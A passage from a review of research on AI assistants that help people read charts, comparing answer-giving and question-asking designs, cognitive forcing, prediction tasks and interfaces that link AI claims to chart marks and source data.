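| Direct answer | Explains, as soon as the chart opens, that the rate rose from 4% to 5% and that the axis exaggerates the rise | Read the text |
| Answer on request | Gives the same explanation, but only when the reader asks | Think of the question |
| Hint | Points out that the axis does not start at zero | Work out what this does to the bars |
| Guiding question | Asks how much the rate rose and whether the bars give the same impression | Find the values, compare them and put the result into words |
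| Own prediction first | Hides this year's bar and asks the reader to draw it | Commit to an expectation, then account for the gap |

The order is approximate because a vague hint can require more effort from the reader than an easy question. A passive assistant gives answers on request, while a proactive one mainly asks guiding questions and gives hints to readers who get stuck.

### A trial of three kinds of help

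The best evidence on this choice comes from a randomised trial by Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension*. In the trial, 117 students with backgrounds in healthcare, medicine or nursing interpreted the same three kinds of display of a simulated hospital ward as in Jin and colleagues' study of AI literacy: a bar chart, a network diagram and a map.

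Each student completed three rounds, with new data each time but the same three types of display. In every round they wrote 100 to 150 words about the displays and then answered six multiple-choice questions. They had no help in the first round. In the second, 36 students received "data stories", versions of the displays with explanatory titles, annotations and highlighting. Another 41 could ask a passive assistant questions, and 40 worked with a proactive one. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o and drew on documents about the ward exercise. In the third round, the students again had no help.

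The proactive assistant followed a script of six questions that educators and researchers had written. It described a display in one sentence, asked one question at a time and commented on the reply. If the student got something wrong, it gave a hint and asked them to try again.

Students answered the multiple-choice questions without support in every round, including the second. The scores therefore reflect what they had understood, and not what an assistant could tell them at the time. The median scores out of 6 were:

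| Help in the second round | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stories | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Passive assistant | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Proactive assistant | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The groups' scores did not differ significantly in the first two rounds, but they did in the third (p = .005), where the kind of help accounted for roughly 8% of the variation (eta squared = 0.08). Students who had worked with the proactive assistant did better than those who had used the passive one (p = .003) or the data stories (p = .007), and they were the only group to improve significantly again after the help ended. All three groups became faster, with average times per correct answer falling from 72 to 98 seconds to about 36, and did not differ significantly in speed.

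Yan and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on visualisation literacy, measured with the mini-VLAT. More literate students scored higher in the third round, but the analysis found no interaction between literacy and the kind of help. A trial with about 40 people per group could easily miss a moderate interaction, so this result does not justify the paper's conclusion that all three kinds are equally beneficial at every level of literacy. Still, with no interaction found, a low mini-VLAT score is not yet a good reason to give someone questions instead of answers, or the reverse.

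### How much of the gain came from the assistant

Every group had help at some point, so practice may account for part of the rise from 3 to 5. Yan and colleagues tried to rule this out by pooling all the students' scores. They report a significant "decrease" of 1.36 points from the first round to the second, but every group's median rose, so they probably mean that first-round scores were 1.36 points lower. Either way, pooling cannot separate practice from help, because every student had both between those rounds.

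Rehearsal might explain why the proactive group finished ahead. Simple practice cannot, since every group did the same tasks. The assistant asked who the main communicators in the network were, and a test question was about whom one of the nurses had communicated with. Students in the proactive group had therefore covered much of the same material as the test, with feedback, one round earlier. They still had to apply what they had learned to new data, which takes more than remembering an answer. But they did so within the same session of about an hour, and nobody tested them on a type of chart that the script had not covered.

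Exclusions are a smaller worry. Yan and colleagues dropped 24 of 141 responses because the students had not finished the writing. If the questions had driven away less motivated students, the proactive group would look better than it should. If the students were split evenly, with 47 in each group, the proactive group lost seven, the passive group six and the data-story group eleven. The proactive assistant does not seem to have driven away more people than the other kinds of help.

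The trial also cannot show which feature of the proactive assistant helped. The assistant asked questions, gave feedback and made sure that students looked at all three displays, and any of these could have produced the advantage. A printed worksheet with the same six questions might have given students some of the same benefit.

### Why the passive assistant did no visible harm

Students with the passive assistant improved from a median of 3 to 5 and kept the gain after the assistant was removed. This at first seems to conflict with Choe and colleagues' finding that an LLM assistant led people to engage less and draw fewer insights.

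The two studies measured different things. Choe and colleagues counted the insights people drew while exploring. Yan and colleagues set fixed questions and did not analyse the students' writing, which might have shown a loss of engagement. Their trial also made it hard to disengage, because everyone had to write about all three displays and then answer questions alone, whereas a person at home can close the chart after the first reply.

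Many students may also have hardly used the passive assistant, in which case it could not have made them dependent. In Jin and colleagues' study, about a third of those with the passive assistant made little use of it. That study and this one probably describe the same students, because their groups were the same sizes, 41 and 40, and had the same median scores in the first two rounds. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment in favour of proactive assistants.

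Students with the passive assistant showed no visible harm compared with their own starting point, but they finished a point lower than the proactive group. For someone who wants to learn, a passive assistant may take the place of better teaching.

### Making readers commit before they see the answer

Guiding questions teach people to read a chart, while cognitive forcing only aims to stop them from accepting an AI's answer without thought. The idea comes from medicine and other safety-critical work, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

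Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with something that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to revise it.

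When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same pictures, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly.

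Across all the pictures, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%). Any improvement when the AI was wrong must have been mostly offset by worse answers when it was right, where the published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing therefore replaced some overreliance with underreliance. That tradeoff is worthwhile where the AI errs often or its errors are serious, as with misleading charts, but not for reading values off a clean bar chart.

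People also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). On average, they trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who chose among versions by user ratings could easily discard the one that protects against overreliance.

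Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, but their results only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly on the full task, which required identifying the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts on identifying the ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points).

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites a study in which partial AI solutions, which are close to hints, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. A complete solution may give people more to check, so designers should not assume that withholding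 part of an answer is safer.

### Questions that help and questions that lull

The closest test of cognitive forcing with LLMs concerns writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the AI's draft. Before they could judge the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, some did both, and some did neither.

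The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have hindered. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose questions by popularity. A chart assistant could ask a similar question about the assumptions behind the word "jumped". On the unemployment chart, the reader might reply that it assumes the bars are in proportion to the rates. Ghosh and colleagues did not study charts, though, and a novice may find the assumptions behind a chart harder to see than those behind a writing plan.

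Some questions from an assistant make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a pair of earbuds. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

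The likely reason is that people feel understood when they are asked questions, and so see less need to check. The recommendations also reflected people's answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of a tailored reply. Still, Zheng and colleagues have identified a risk for designers who count any question as engagement. If a chart assistant asks "Would you like a short summary or a detailed one?", the answer reveals the reader's preference but doesn't teach her anything about the chart. She has to look at the chart to answer a question like "Where does the axis start?"

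### Predicting the data before seeing it

The most demanding form of help asks readers to predict the data before they see them. In 2015 the *New York Times* published "You Draw It", an interactive graphic in which readers drew a line for how parents' income relates to their children's chances of attending college before seeing the real one. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested whether such predictions help people take in a chart.

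The experiment used the percentages of Hispanic, White and Black voters in two US states who voted Republican in 2008, at two income levels. Some of the 378 participants saw a chart with one ethnic group missing, marked where they predicted its points would be, and then saw the real values next to their predictions. Some of them also wrote an explanation of the gap between the two or received feedback on it. Other participants explained the data without predicting anything, or only examined it. A few minutes later, after an unrelated puzzle, everyone tried to recall the percentages.

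People who predicted the chart were off by 2.3 percentage points less per value than people who only examined it. The improvement was 3.5 points for people who predicted and got feedback, 4.1 for people who predicted and explained the gap between their prediction and the data, and 3.5 for people who explained the chart without predicting. These four improvements did not differ significantly, so asking readers to explain a chart in their own words may work as well as having them predict it, and it needs no special interface. Only prediction combined with an explanation or feedback helped people remember trends.

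The benefit depended on the material. With unfamiliar data on blood sugar in mice, predicting helped only when combined with explanation or feedback. With the calories in fast food, which people could already estimate quite well, no technique helped. Predicting also didn't help people who received the voting data as text. If a reader types a guess and a chat assistant types back the true number, the effect may disappear, because Kim and colleagues found it only where people could see the gap in the chart.

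Predicting values can also bias how people remember them. For 76% of the values that people had predicted, the error in their memory went in the same direction as the error in their prediction. Someone who expects unemployment to have risen sharply may later remember a bigger rise than the chart showed.

Recalling percentages after a few minutes is a modest outcome. Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) found more encouraging evidence about skill in a companion study, *Imagining Replications*. People who drew their predictions of how an experiment would turn out if repeated became better at making such predictions for new experiments. Both studies predate chart assistants, so applying them to an LLM is an extrapolation. A reader who uploads a screenshot has also already seen the data, so she can't be asked to predict it. The closest substitute is the design in which the reader states her own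 interpretation, sees the assistant's, and then can revise hers.

### Matching the help to the moment

More effort from the reader is not always better, so a designer needs a way to decide when to ask for it. *Disrupting Cognitive Passivity* (Ahn, Kim and Bach, 2026) proposes one called cognitive alignment, which compares what the situation demands of the person with what the AI does. The demand is "receptive" if the person only needs to take in or confirm information, and "deliberative" if they need to reason something out. The AI either gives information or asks questions that draw out the person's reasoning.

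| What the moment demands | The AI gives an answer | The AI asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive: taking in or confirming information | Aligned | Cognitive friction |
| Deliberative: reasoning something out | Cognitive passivity | Aligned |

The paper's printed list labels the top-left case as one in which the AI asks questions. This must be a slip, because the list later defines friction as that same combination.

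An analyst feels friction when she asks which month a line peaks in and the assistant responds, "What do you notice about the shape of the line?" She loses time and may give up on the assistant. A passive reader doesn't feel that anything is wrong. In the paper's example, a novice asks whether to use a pie chart or a bar chart, is told to use a bar chart, and never considers why it suits the purpose better. Readers can be passive even when they pay attention. *Observing Without Doing* (2025) is a study of 14 programming students, many of whom studied an LLM's solutions closely but skipped the practice they needed to solve such problems alone.

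Ahn, Kim and Bach argue that novices often cannot tell that they need to reason, because passivity is comfortable. They call this demand opacity. An experienced practitioner knows when she only wants confirmation, but a novice is likely to choose the easier option and be satisfied with it. One remedy they suggest is for the assistant to ask questions by default when the user is a learner or novice.

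The framework is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it doesn't explain the hardest part, how to determine what a reader needs at a given moment. Knowing that the reader is a novice isn't enough, because someone who has never seen a network diagram, and will never see another, may need one fact from it and no lesson. The sorting rule for direct answers helps because it is based on the question, the chart, the stakes and the reader's purpose. The assistant can see the question and usually the chart, but it can learn the purpose only from the reader or whoever set the task. A default of asking questions therefore suits a course better than a newspaper's website.

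### A chatbot that questions like a mentor

Much of the evidence for the framework comes from a study of chart design, not chart reading. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) first compared how human experts and ChatGPT advised 12 practitioners on their charts. ChatGPT presented ready-made solutions 73 times and never gave a hint or a principle. The experts presented solutions 23 times and gave hints, principles or relevant knowledge 32 times.

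The researchers then built DesignMentor, a version of ChatGPT instructed to behave more like the experts. It asks what the chart is for and who will read it, then diagnoses a problem, offers hints and principles, and shows a solution only when necessary. At the end it asks the person to reflect on what they would change. In one exchange, a participant had used violin plots for answers on a rating scale. DesignMentor asked whether that was the right choice for such data, explained that stacked bars make comparison easier, and mentioned that academic papers often use them. He switched, and said the process had made the decision easy.

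In the main study, 24 visualisation practitioners (some captions say 25) discussed a chart of their own with DesignMentor and with ordinary ChatGPT, for up to ten minutes per tool. Conversations with DesignMentor had twice as many turns (6.2 against 3.1). Participants rated DesignMentor higher for making them aware of their design decisions (4.16 against 2.92 out of 5), but rated the two about the same for helping them identify next steps. DesignMentor also seemed to take more mental effort, but that difference was not significant.

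People noticed the difference and mostly liked it, but these results do not show that anyone's charts improved or that anyone reasoned better afterwards without the chatbot. The researchers also count replies to the chatbot's questions as signs of deeper reasoning, but a chatbot that asks more questions will get more replies even if people put little thought into them.

Which assistant people preferred depended on how far along their work was (p = .006). Everyone who was still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 91% of those developing a chart, but 64% of those evaluating a finished one preferred ordinary ChatGPT. Judging by the percentages, the developing and evaluating groups probably had 11 people each, which would leave only two or three in the exploring group. One participant with a finished design said, "I just wanted answers," and complained that explaining everything felt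 like a waste of time.

The role of expertise was less clear. About 80% of novices preferred DesignMentor, while 55% of advanced and expert participants leaned towards ChatGPT, but the association was not significant (p = .235). The idea that experts want answers and novices want questions therefore has weaker support than the framework suggests, and the stage of the work is a better guide. Checking an interpretation one has already formed is the chart-reading equivalent of evaluating a finished design, and a reader at that stage probably wants a plain verdict with reasons.

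### One network diagram in two styles

An invented network diagram of a hospital ward shows two nurses, a doctor, a patient and the patient's relative. Arrows run from speaker to listener, and according to the legend, thicker arrows mean more minutes of talk. The thickest arrow runs from Nurse A to the relative.

A student asks a passive assistant, "Who communicated the most?" It replies, "Nurse A did, mainly with the relative, who seems to have been distracting her." The student copies this down and moves on. The assistant named the right person, but the distraction is a guess about causes that the diagram cannot support. The student also believes that a thick arrow means many conversations, which the exchange did not reveal. The assistant would have told her what thickness means if she had asked, but she didn't ask because she thought she already knew.

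A proactive assistant first says that the arrows show who spoke to whom, then asks, "What does the thickness of an arrow show?" She answers, "How often they talked." The assistant asks which unit the legend gives rather than correcting her. She finds "minutes" and changes her answer to how long they talked. The assistant confirms this and asks her to compare the thickest arrow with the one running the other way. She sees that Nurse A talked much more than the relative, and concludes that the relative must have been distracting the nurse. The assistant asks whether the diagram would look any different if the nurse had started the conversation. She realises that it would not, and writes that Nurse A spent longest talking to the relative and that the diagram does not show why.

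The proactive style takes several more exchanges, but it gives the student a better answer and a method for reading the next network diagram. A ward manager who reads such diagrams every week and has forgotten a name should get the first reply, without the guess about distraction.

Questions need as much checking as answers. In Yan and colleagues' trial, the script included a question about how often the nurses communicated with each other compared with everyone else, although thickness in the diagram showed duration rather than frequency. A student who took the wording literally would have learned the same mistake that the invented student began with.

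### When to start, fade and skip the questions

The assistant should open with a question when the reader is learning to read charts or will have to defend a conclusion. A teacher can set this for a whole class. A public tool can let readers choose between an answer and help in working it out, though many who would benefit from the help will choose the answer. The assistant should ask one question at a time, and each should direct the reader to a particular part of the chart. It should ask for the reader's interpretation before giving its own.

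When a reader is stuck, the assistant should increase its help in steps, from a hint to a principle to a worked answer. It is reasonable to give the answer and explain it after two failed attempts, since a third is more likely to annoy the reader than to teach them. The limit of two is a judgement, as no experiment in this report compares different limits.

The quality of the assistant's feedback depends on how well it reads the chart. In the trial, researchers had supplied descriptions of every display, but with an uploaded screenshot, a model could match a colour to the wrong part of the legend and "correct" a reader who was right. If the assistant and the reader disagree, the assistant should name the bar or line it is relying on and ask the reader to look again, without saying she is wrong.

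Scaffolding is temporary by definition, so the assistant should drop questions as the reader improves. It can drop a question once she has handled the same point on two new charts without a hint, and should bring it back when she makes a mistake or meets an unfamiliar type of chart. The question about what the chart cannot show should go last, because people who read values well may still accept an invented cause. The trial offers no guidance on how quickly to drop questions, because its assistant asked everyone the same six and was then removed all at once.

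The assistant doesn't need to ask questions when a reader only wants to look up a value, or when she has already given her own interpretation and wants it checked. It should also give a blind reader the values she asks for, since she can't notice anything about the data until she has them. If the chart has a flaw such as a truncated axis, even a quick answer should mention it directly.

Every question the assistant asks should come with a visible way to get the answer instead. In the meal experiment, a button that revealed the AI's suggestion did not do significantly worse than making people wait or decide first, so letting people choose when to see the answer does not necessarily stop them from reasoning. If a student presses the button every time, her teacher should find out whether the questions are too hard or just slow her down.

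## Making the AI's claims checkable against the chart

A reader who chooses the answer over the question can still check it if the interface makes checking easy. The novices in *Vibe Visualizing* hardly ever tried to check, but ChatGPT gave them only a chart and a paragraph, and they had to work out which part of the chart each sentence described. Several research groups have built tools that link each sentence to the part it describes. People have read charts better with one of these tools, but there is evidence that some visual aids make wrong answers more convincing.

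### From a sentence back to the data

Suppose an assistant says that unemployment rose from 4% to 5%, "a sharp deterioration that reflects weak manufacturing". When the reader hovers over "rose from 4% to 5%", an interface can highlight the two bars the phrase refers to. It can also show the values behind the phrase, 4% and 5%, and their difference of one percentage point. It can let her point instead of type, for example by dragging the taller bar into the question box and asking why it is so tall. Choe and colleagues built an annotation interface that served a similar purpose.

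Finally, the interface can label each part of the sentence as data, judgement or outside knowledge. Without these labels, highlighting the bars for the whole sentence makes them appear to support the claim about manufacturing, which the chart doesn't show.

Labeling claims only as "supported" or "unsupported" is too coarse. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes that readers of AI text based on written sources should see how a supported claim relates to its source. Readers of AI claims about charts also need to see this, so they can tell that "rose from 4% to 5%" repeats the data in two bars, while "deteriorated sharply" is a judgment about the same bars.

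Some tools also let people accept or reject an AI-written statement, or edit a description they find inaccurate, according to *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with charts. These options show readers that their judgement is needed, but readers can still click "accept" without looking at the chart.

### How VizTA ties sentences to marks

*VizTA* deals with charts of statistical distributions, such as box plots. In a preliminary study, nine people thought aloud while reading such charts, and they often pointed at a mark and asked about "this". One wanted an assistant that worked like a conversation in person, "pointing out what I need to focus on without me searching". The resulting system works as follows:

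1. A chart author uploads the data and chooses the settings. VizTA draws the chart and lists an identifier for every mark, such as a dot, a box or a curve.
2. VizTA gives the LLM this list, the data values behind each mark, and an explanation of what each kind of mark means.
3. The reader types a question and can drag marks into it. Each mark becomes a tag that carries its identifier and value, so the LLM knows what "this" refers to.
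4. The LLM writes its answer and adds a mark's identifier wherever it discusses that mark. The software turns these identifiers into small numbered labels.
5. When the reader hovers over a label, the chart highlights the mark and displays its value.

The displayed value comes from the data, not from the LLM. If the LLM writes that the median is 60 and the label shows 55, the reader can see the error without knowing how to read a box plot.

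In the evaluation, 12 people used VizTA and 12 used a version without the links. The VizTA group answered 75.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for the other group (p = .006). When participants explained charts aloud, 98% of the VizTA group's answers were free of misreadings, compared with 75% of the other group's. The VizTA group supported their explanations with 117 exact values, while the other group gave 31. The six VizTA users with lower visualisation literacy scored 70.8%, slightly more than the six people with higher visualisation literacy in the other group (68.8%).

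These results do not show that the links caused the improvement. The comparison version also lacked the data values and the explanations of the marks, so its LLM had less information about the chart, and one user complained that it could not provide precise values. VizTA's better answers alone might explain the difference. VizTA also rarely got values wrong, so people had few errors to catch, and the study cannot show whether the links help readers notice a false claim.

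The study also can't show how well VizTA would work for the general public. Every participant had scored at least 6 out of 12 on the mini-VLAT, and most were graduate students comfortable with data. Even in this group, some of the users with lower visualization literacy relied heavily on VizTA's guidance.

### How ViStruct breaks a question into steps

VizTA needs the data behind the chart. *ViStruct* (2025) describes a system that needs only a picture of the chart and a question, such as the VLAT question about which country has the smallest proportion of gold medals.

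1. A vision-language model identifies the chart type, the axes and the variables.
2. An LLM divides the question into small operations, such as filtering or finding a value. It then makes each one more specific and removes repetitions.
3. Image-processing software finds the text and coloured shapes in the picture and numbers them. The vision-language model gives each a name, such as "Gold medal for the USA".
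4. For each step, ViStruct highlights the regions that matter and draws guides, such as a line from the top of a bar to the axis.

For the medal question, the steps are to isolate the gold segments, read their heights, divide each by the height of the whole bar, and compare the results. Readers can edit or reorder the steps. Here they could delete the division step, which changes nothing because every bar in the chart stands for 100%. Unlike an assistant that asks guiding questions, ViStruct supplies the reasoning, so a reader can click through the steps without thinking them through.

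The developers ran ViStruct five times on each of 45 questions from the VLAT and mini-VLAT, and it produced correct output in 192 of the 225 runs (85%). It was reliable at finding values, but less so on abstract tasks such as judging correlations in bubble charts.

Twenty people then reviewed the tool: 12 undergraduates who had taken a visualisation course, four graduate researchers and four industry analysts. They rated its guidance 6.14 out of 7 and the accuracy of its steps and highlighted regions 5.93. But the tool is meant for novices, and these reviewers rated their own expertise 6.35 out of 7. No one has tested whether it helps novices, or whether they would notice when it goes wrong, as it did in about one run in seven.

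### When the highlight is wrong, or right but beside the point

Many of ViStruct's failures began with a region it had missed or split into pieces. General-purpose models have similar trouble finding marks in a picture. *ChartREG++* (2026) tested whether models could locate the marks that a phrase refers to, using a score that penalises both wrong and missed marks. No model reached 50%. When the task was to place a point on each mark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33–37% and GPT-5.2 scored 19–31%. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that works from a screenshot should present its highlights as guesses. VizTA avoids the problem by looking marks up in a list.

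An AI can highlight the right parts of a chart and still give a wrong answer. *RefChartQA* (2025) describes a case where a model found the right elements of a chart but failed to add them up. A reader who sees the right bars highlighted may assume the total is correct. For any calculated claim, the interface should therefore show the calculation as well as the highlights.

### The choice behind the film budgets

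Some errors arise before the chart exists. Two participants in *Vibe Visualizing* asked ChatGPT about trends in film budgets and got line charts that had almost identical designs but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's budgets in one chart and added them up in the other. Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT often made such choices without disclosing them.

Suppose, for example, that studios release 10 films in one year, with an average budget of $50 million, and 20 films in a later year, with an average budget of $40 million.

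Total budget: 10 × 50 = $500 million, then 20 × 40 = $800 million, a rise of 60%.

Mean budget: $50 million, then $40 million, a fall of 20%.

Both calculations are correct. The number of films doubled while the average fell to 0.8 of its earlier value, and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

A false claim can pass every check that VizTA's links would allow. Suppose the assistant plots the totals, labels the axis "Production budget" and falsely writes that films are getting more expensive. When the reader hovers over the sentence, the line lights up and the values $500 million and $800 million appear, both of which match the chart.

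The label "Total budget of all films released that year" would have alerted a careful reader. Adding the number of films, 10 and then 20, would have let her work out the budget per film and see the error. A note that the data were "aggregated by year" would not have helped, since it is true of both charts.

The reader of the other chart also needs the number of films. The average could have fallen because it now includes ten cheaper films, at $30 million each, alongside ten that cost as much as before, in which case no comparable film became cheaper.

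Besides averaging and adding, the choice of which data to include matters. *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* (2025) lists 13 operations that affect how much of the data a chart reveals, including taking a subset. When Lee and colleagues gave the novices' opening prompts to Claude, it sometimes left out film genres with few films, or cars listed with zero horsepower, without mentioning it. Leaving out those cars is probably sensible, but readers can't judge that if they don't know about the omission.

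Five of the 20 novices said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its choices, which it did only 13 times. They wanted explanations in order to trust the system, which is different from wanting to check it.

### Five proposals and their caveats

Lee and colleagues turned the failures they observed into five recommendations for systems that draw and explain charts.

| Recommendation | What the system would do | Caveat |
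|---|---|---|
| Review charts in a separate step | Check each chart against explicit criteria and fix any faults before showing it | The review cannot fully assess a chart if the user's aim is unclear |
| Disclose choices where they matter | Put "total per year" next to the line or claim it affects | Showing every choice would overwhelm novices and hide the important ones |
| Offer independent views | Pair the chart with values calculated directly from the source data | Agreement shows that the views are consistent, not that they are correct |
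| Provide fixed editing controls | Change only the axis or filter the user selects, and preview the change | Controls help only once somebody has found the problem |
| Present each interpretation as a claim to test | Ask the reader to find the supporting pattern, then reveal the marks and values | Reading the claim first may lead people to look for confirmation |

A second view could have exposed the false claim about film costs, but only if it was calculated independently. If the assistant uses the same yearly totals for a chart and a table, the two will agree and the reader will feel reassured. Going back to the individual films to calculate their number and average cost would contradict the claim. This is why Lee and colleagues also want systems to show the source data and calculations behind each view. They cite Claude's dashboards, which put summary figures beside the charts, as an example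 of an opportunity for this kind of checking. But they only replayed prompts on Claude, so they did not observe whether readers compare the figures with the charts.

An assistant usually shows a chart and then explains it, but it could instead present its interpretation first, as a claim to test. The reader would see "Claim: films are getting more expensive" and have to find the evidence. She might look for the cost of a film, discover that the axis shows only totals, and reject the claim. But she might just as easily point to the rising line and be satisfied. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that the interface also encourage readers to look for contradictory evidence. It could prompt them to consider whether the line would also rise if studios made more films at a lower cost each.

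People who already expect a pattern may be especially inclined to confirm it. Half of the novices asked ChatGPT at least once to make a particular pattern stand out, although the charts from those sessions were no worse on most measures. Leaning towards a conclusion can also affect the AI's analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), 57% of AI analysis runs in a strongly confirmation-seeking role failed a validity screen, compared with 23% in a neutral role.

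The five recommendations are untested. Lee and colleagues inferred them from what went wrong and did not build a system that follows them. They leave it to future work to test whether disclosure and links between claims and evidence help people detect errors without taking too much effort.

### Visual aids that lent weight to wrong answers

The experience with LinkQ is a reason for caution. LinkQ answers questions by using an LLM to translate them into queries to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. Its developers worked with practitioners to design five visual aids for checking the query and the answer: a diagram of the stage the LLM had reached, the query with an explanation, a table of the items in the query, a graph of the query's structure, and a graph of the results. Icons also warned of text the LLM might have made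 up.

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* reports how 14 practitioners used LinkQ, including eight who rated themselves as experts in knowledge graphs. The researchers warned them that LinkQ would make mistakes, demonstrated one, and included questions that it tended to get wrong. Participants still often believed its wrong answers. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but supposed that the recent sequel might explain it. When LinkQ wrongly reported no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

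The researchers mainly suspect the stage diagram, which was also the participants' favourite. It shows that the LLM is searching for an item or writing a query, but it looks the same whether the LLM finds the right item or the wrong one. The graph of the query's structure seems to have misled experts in particular. One expert looked it over, thought it was good, and was certain before running the query that the answer would be correct.

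Seven participants checked answers by following links to the underlying database entries, and five looked up related facts, for example confirming that the singer Fergie appeared in the cast list of *Poseidon*. Four accepted answers without trying to verify them.

Nobody used LinkQ without the visual aids, so the study cannot prove that the aids increased trust in wrong answers. The evidence is what participants said and did while thinking aloud. But the participants were experienced, had been warned, and used purpose-built tools, so chart readers at home are unlikely to be more careful.

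### A view that helped people find an error

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of a workplace chatbot, had a more encouraging result. The researchers added a map of a company's documents to the chat. Each document is a dot inside a box for its topic, and the dot lights up when the chatbot retrieves that document for an answer. Someone who asks about marketing can see at once whether the chatbot retrieved the marketing documents. They can also open individual files or drag a group of them into their next question.

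Fourteen people tried an ordinary chat and then VizCopilot, using the records of an invented company. The chatbot consistently treated employees with the same name as one person, so its answer to "Who is Liam Johnson?" combined several people. With VizCopilot, ten of the 14 noticed the mistake by glancing at the files.

Trust and confidence also rose. People tended not to check when a question felt simple, and they often misjudged this. The researchers do not report how many people noticed the error in the ordinary chat, and everyone used that version first, so the map may not fully explain the result.

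LinkQ's stage diagram showed what the LLM was doing, whereas VizCopilot showed the material the LLM had used. Readers could see that files about two different Liam Johnsons contradicted an answer describing only one, which a diagram of the chatbot's progress would not have revealed. This difference cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because LinkQ also linked to its sources and the errors in one study may have been easier to spot. Neither study involved reading charts.

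### Evidence compared with an AI's justification

Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of an aid matters in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could use the full article to check the answers, another could use three relevant passages from it, and a third could use an AI-written explanation.

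Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the article (86%), the passages (83%) and the explanation (81%), but the kinds of mistakes did. The published averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the article, 19% with the passages and 60% with the explanation. They rejected about 9% of the right answers with the article, 16% with the passages and 2% with the explanation. The passages therefore led to some underreliance, and the explanation led to a lot of overreliance.

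If only 5% of the AI's answers were wrong and people behaved in the same way, those with the explanation would be right about 95% of the time and those with the passages about 84%. But people who accepted every answer would also be right 95% of the time, so the explanation would add almost nothing as a check.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. The researchers told the AI to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm. However, other evidence also favours showing sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones.

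### When an aid prompts checking and when it only reassures

An aid can expose an error only if it would look different when the claim is false than when it is true, which designers can check before building anything. In the film example, the total budget rises from $500 million to $800 million, and the assistant wrongly writes that films are getting more expensive. The table compares what each aid would show in this case with what it would show if the totals were the same but the claim were true.

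| Aid | What the reader sees | What she would see if the claim were true |
|---|---|---|
| Progress display | "Grouping films by year, drawing chart" | The same |
| AI's justification | "Budgets rose from $500 million to $800 million" | The same |
| Highlighted line with its values | A rise from $500 million to $800 million | The same |
| Totals with the number of films | $500 million for 10 films, then $800 million for 20 | $800 million for fewer than 16 films |
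| Mean calculated from the individual films | A fall from $50 million to $40 million | A rise |

The progress display, the justification and the highlighted line can reassure the reader about this claim but not help them check it. The highlight would still help the reader catch a different error, such as a misread value, so designers need to ask whether a feature helps readers check each kind of claim the assistant makes.

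The reader must also be able to use the aid. LinkQ users with little knowledge graph experience almost never looked at the queries because they could not tell good ones from bad. Highlighting does not help blind readers. Readers need the least skill to interpret a number that contradicts the sentence beside it.

Even a useful aid may lower people's trust in an AI without making them rely on it less. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers and flagged unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when they edited it, apparently to avoid demanding work under time pressure.

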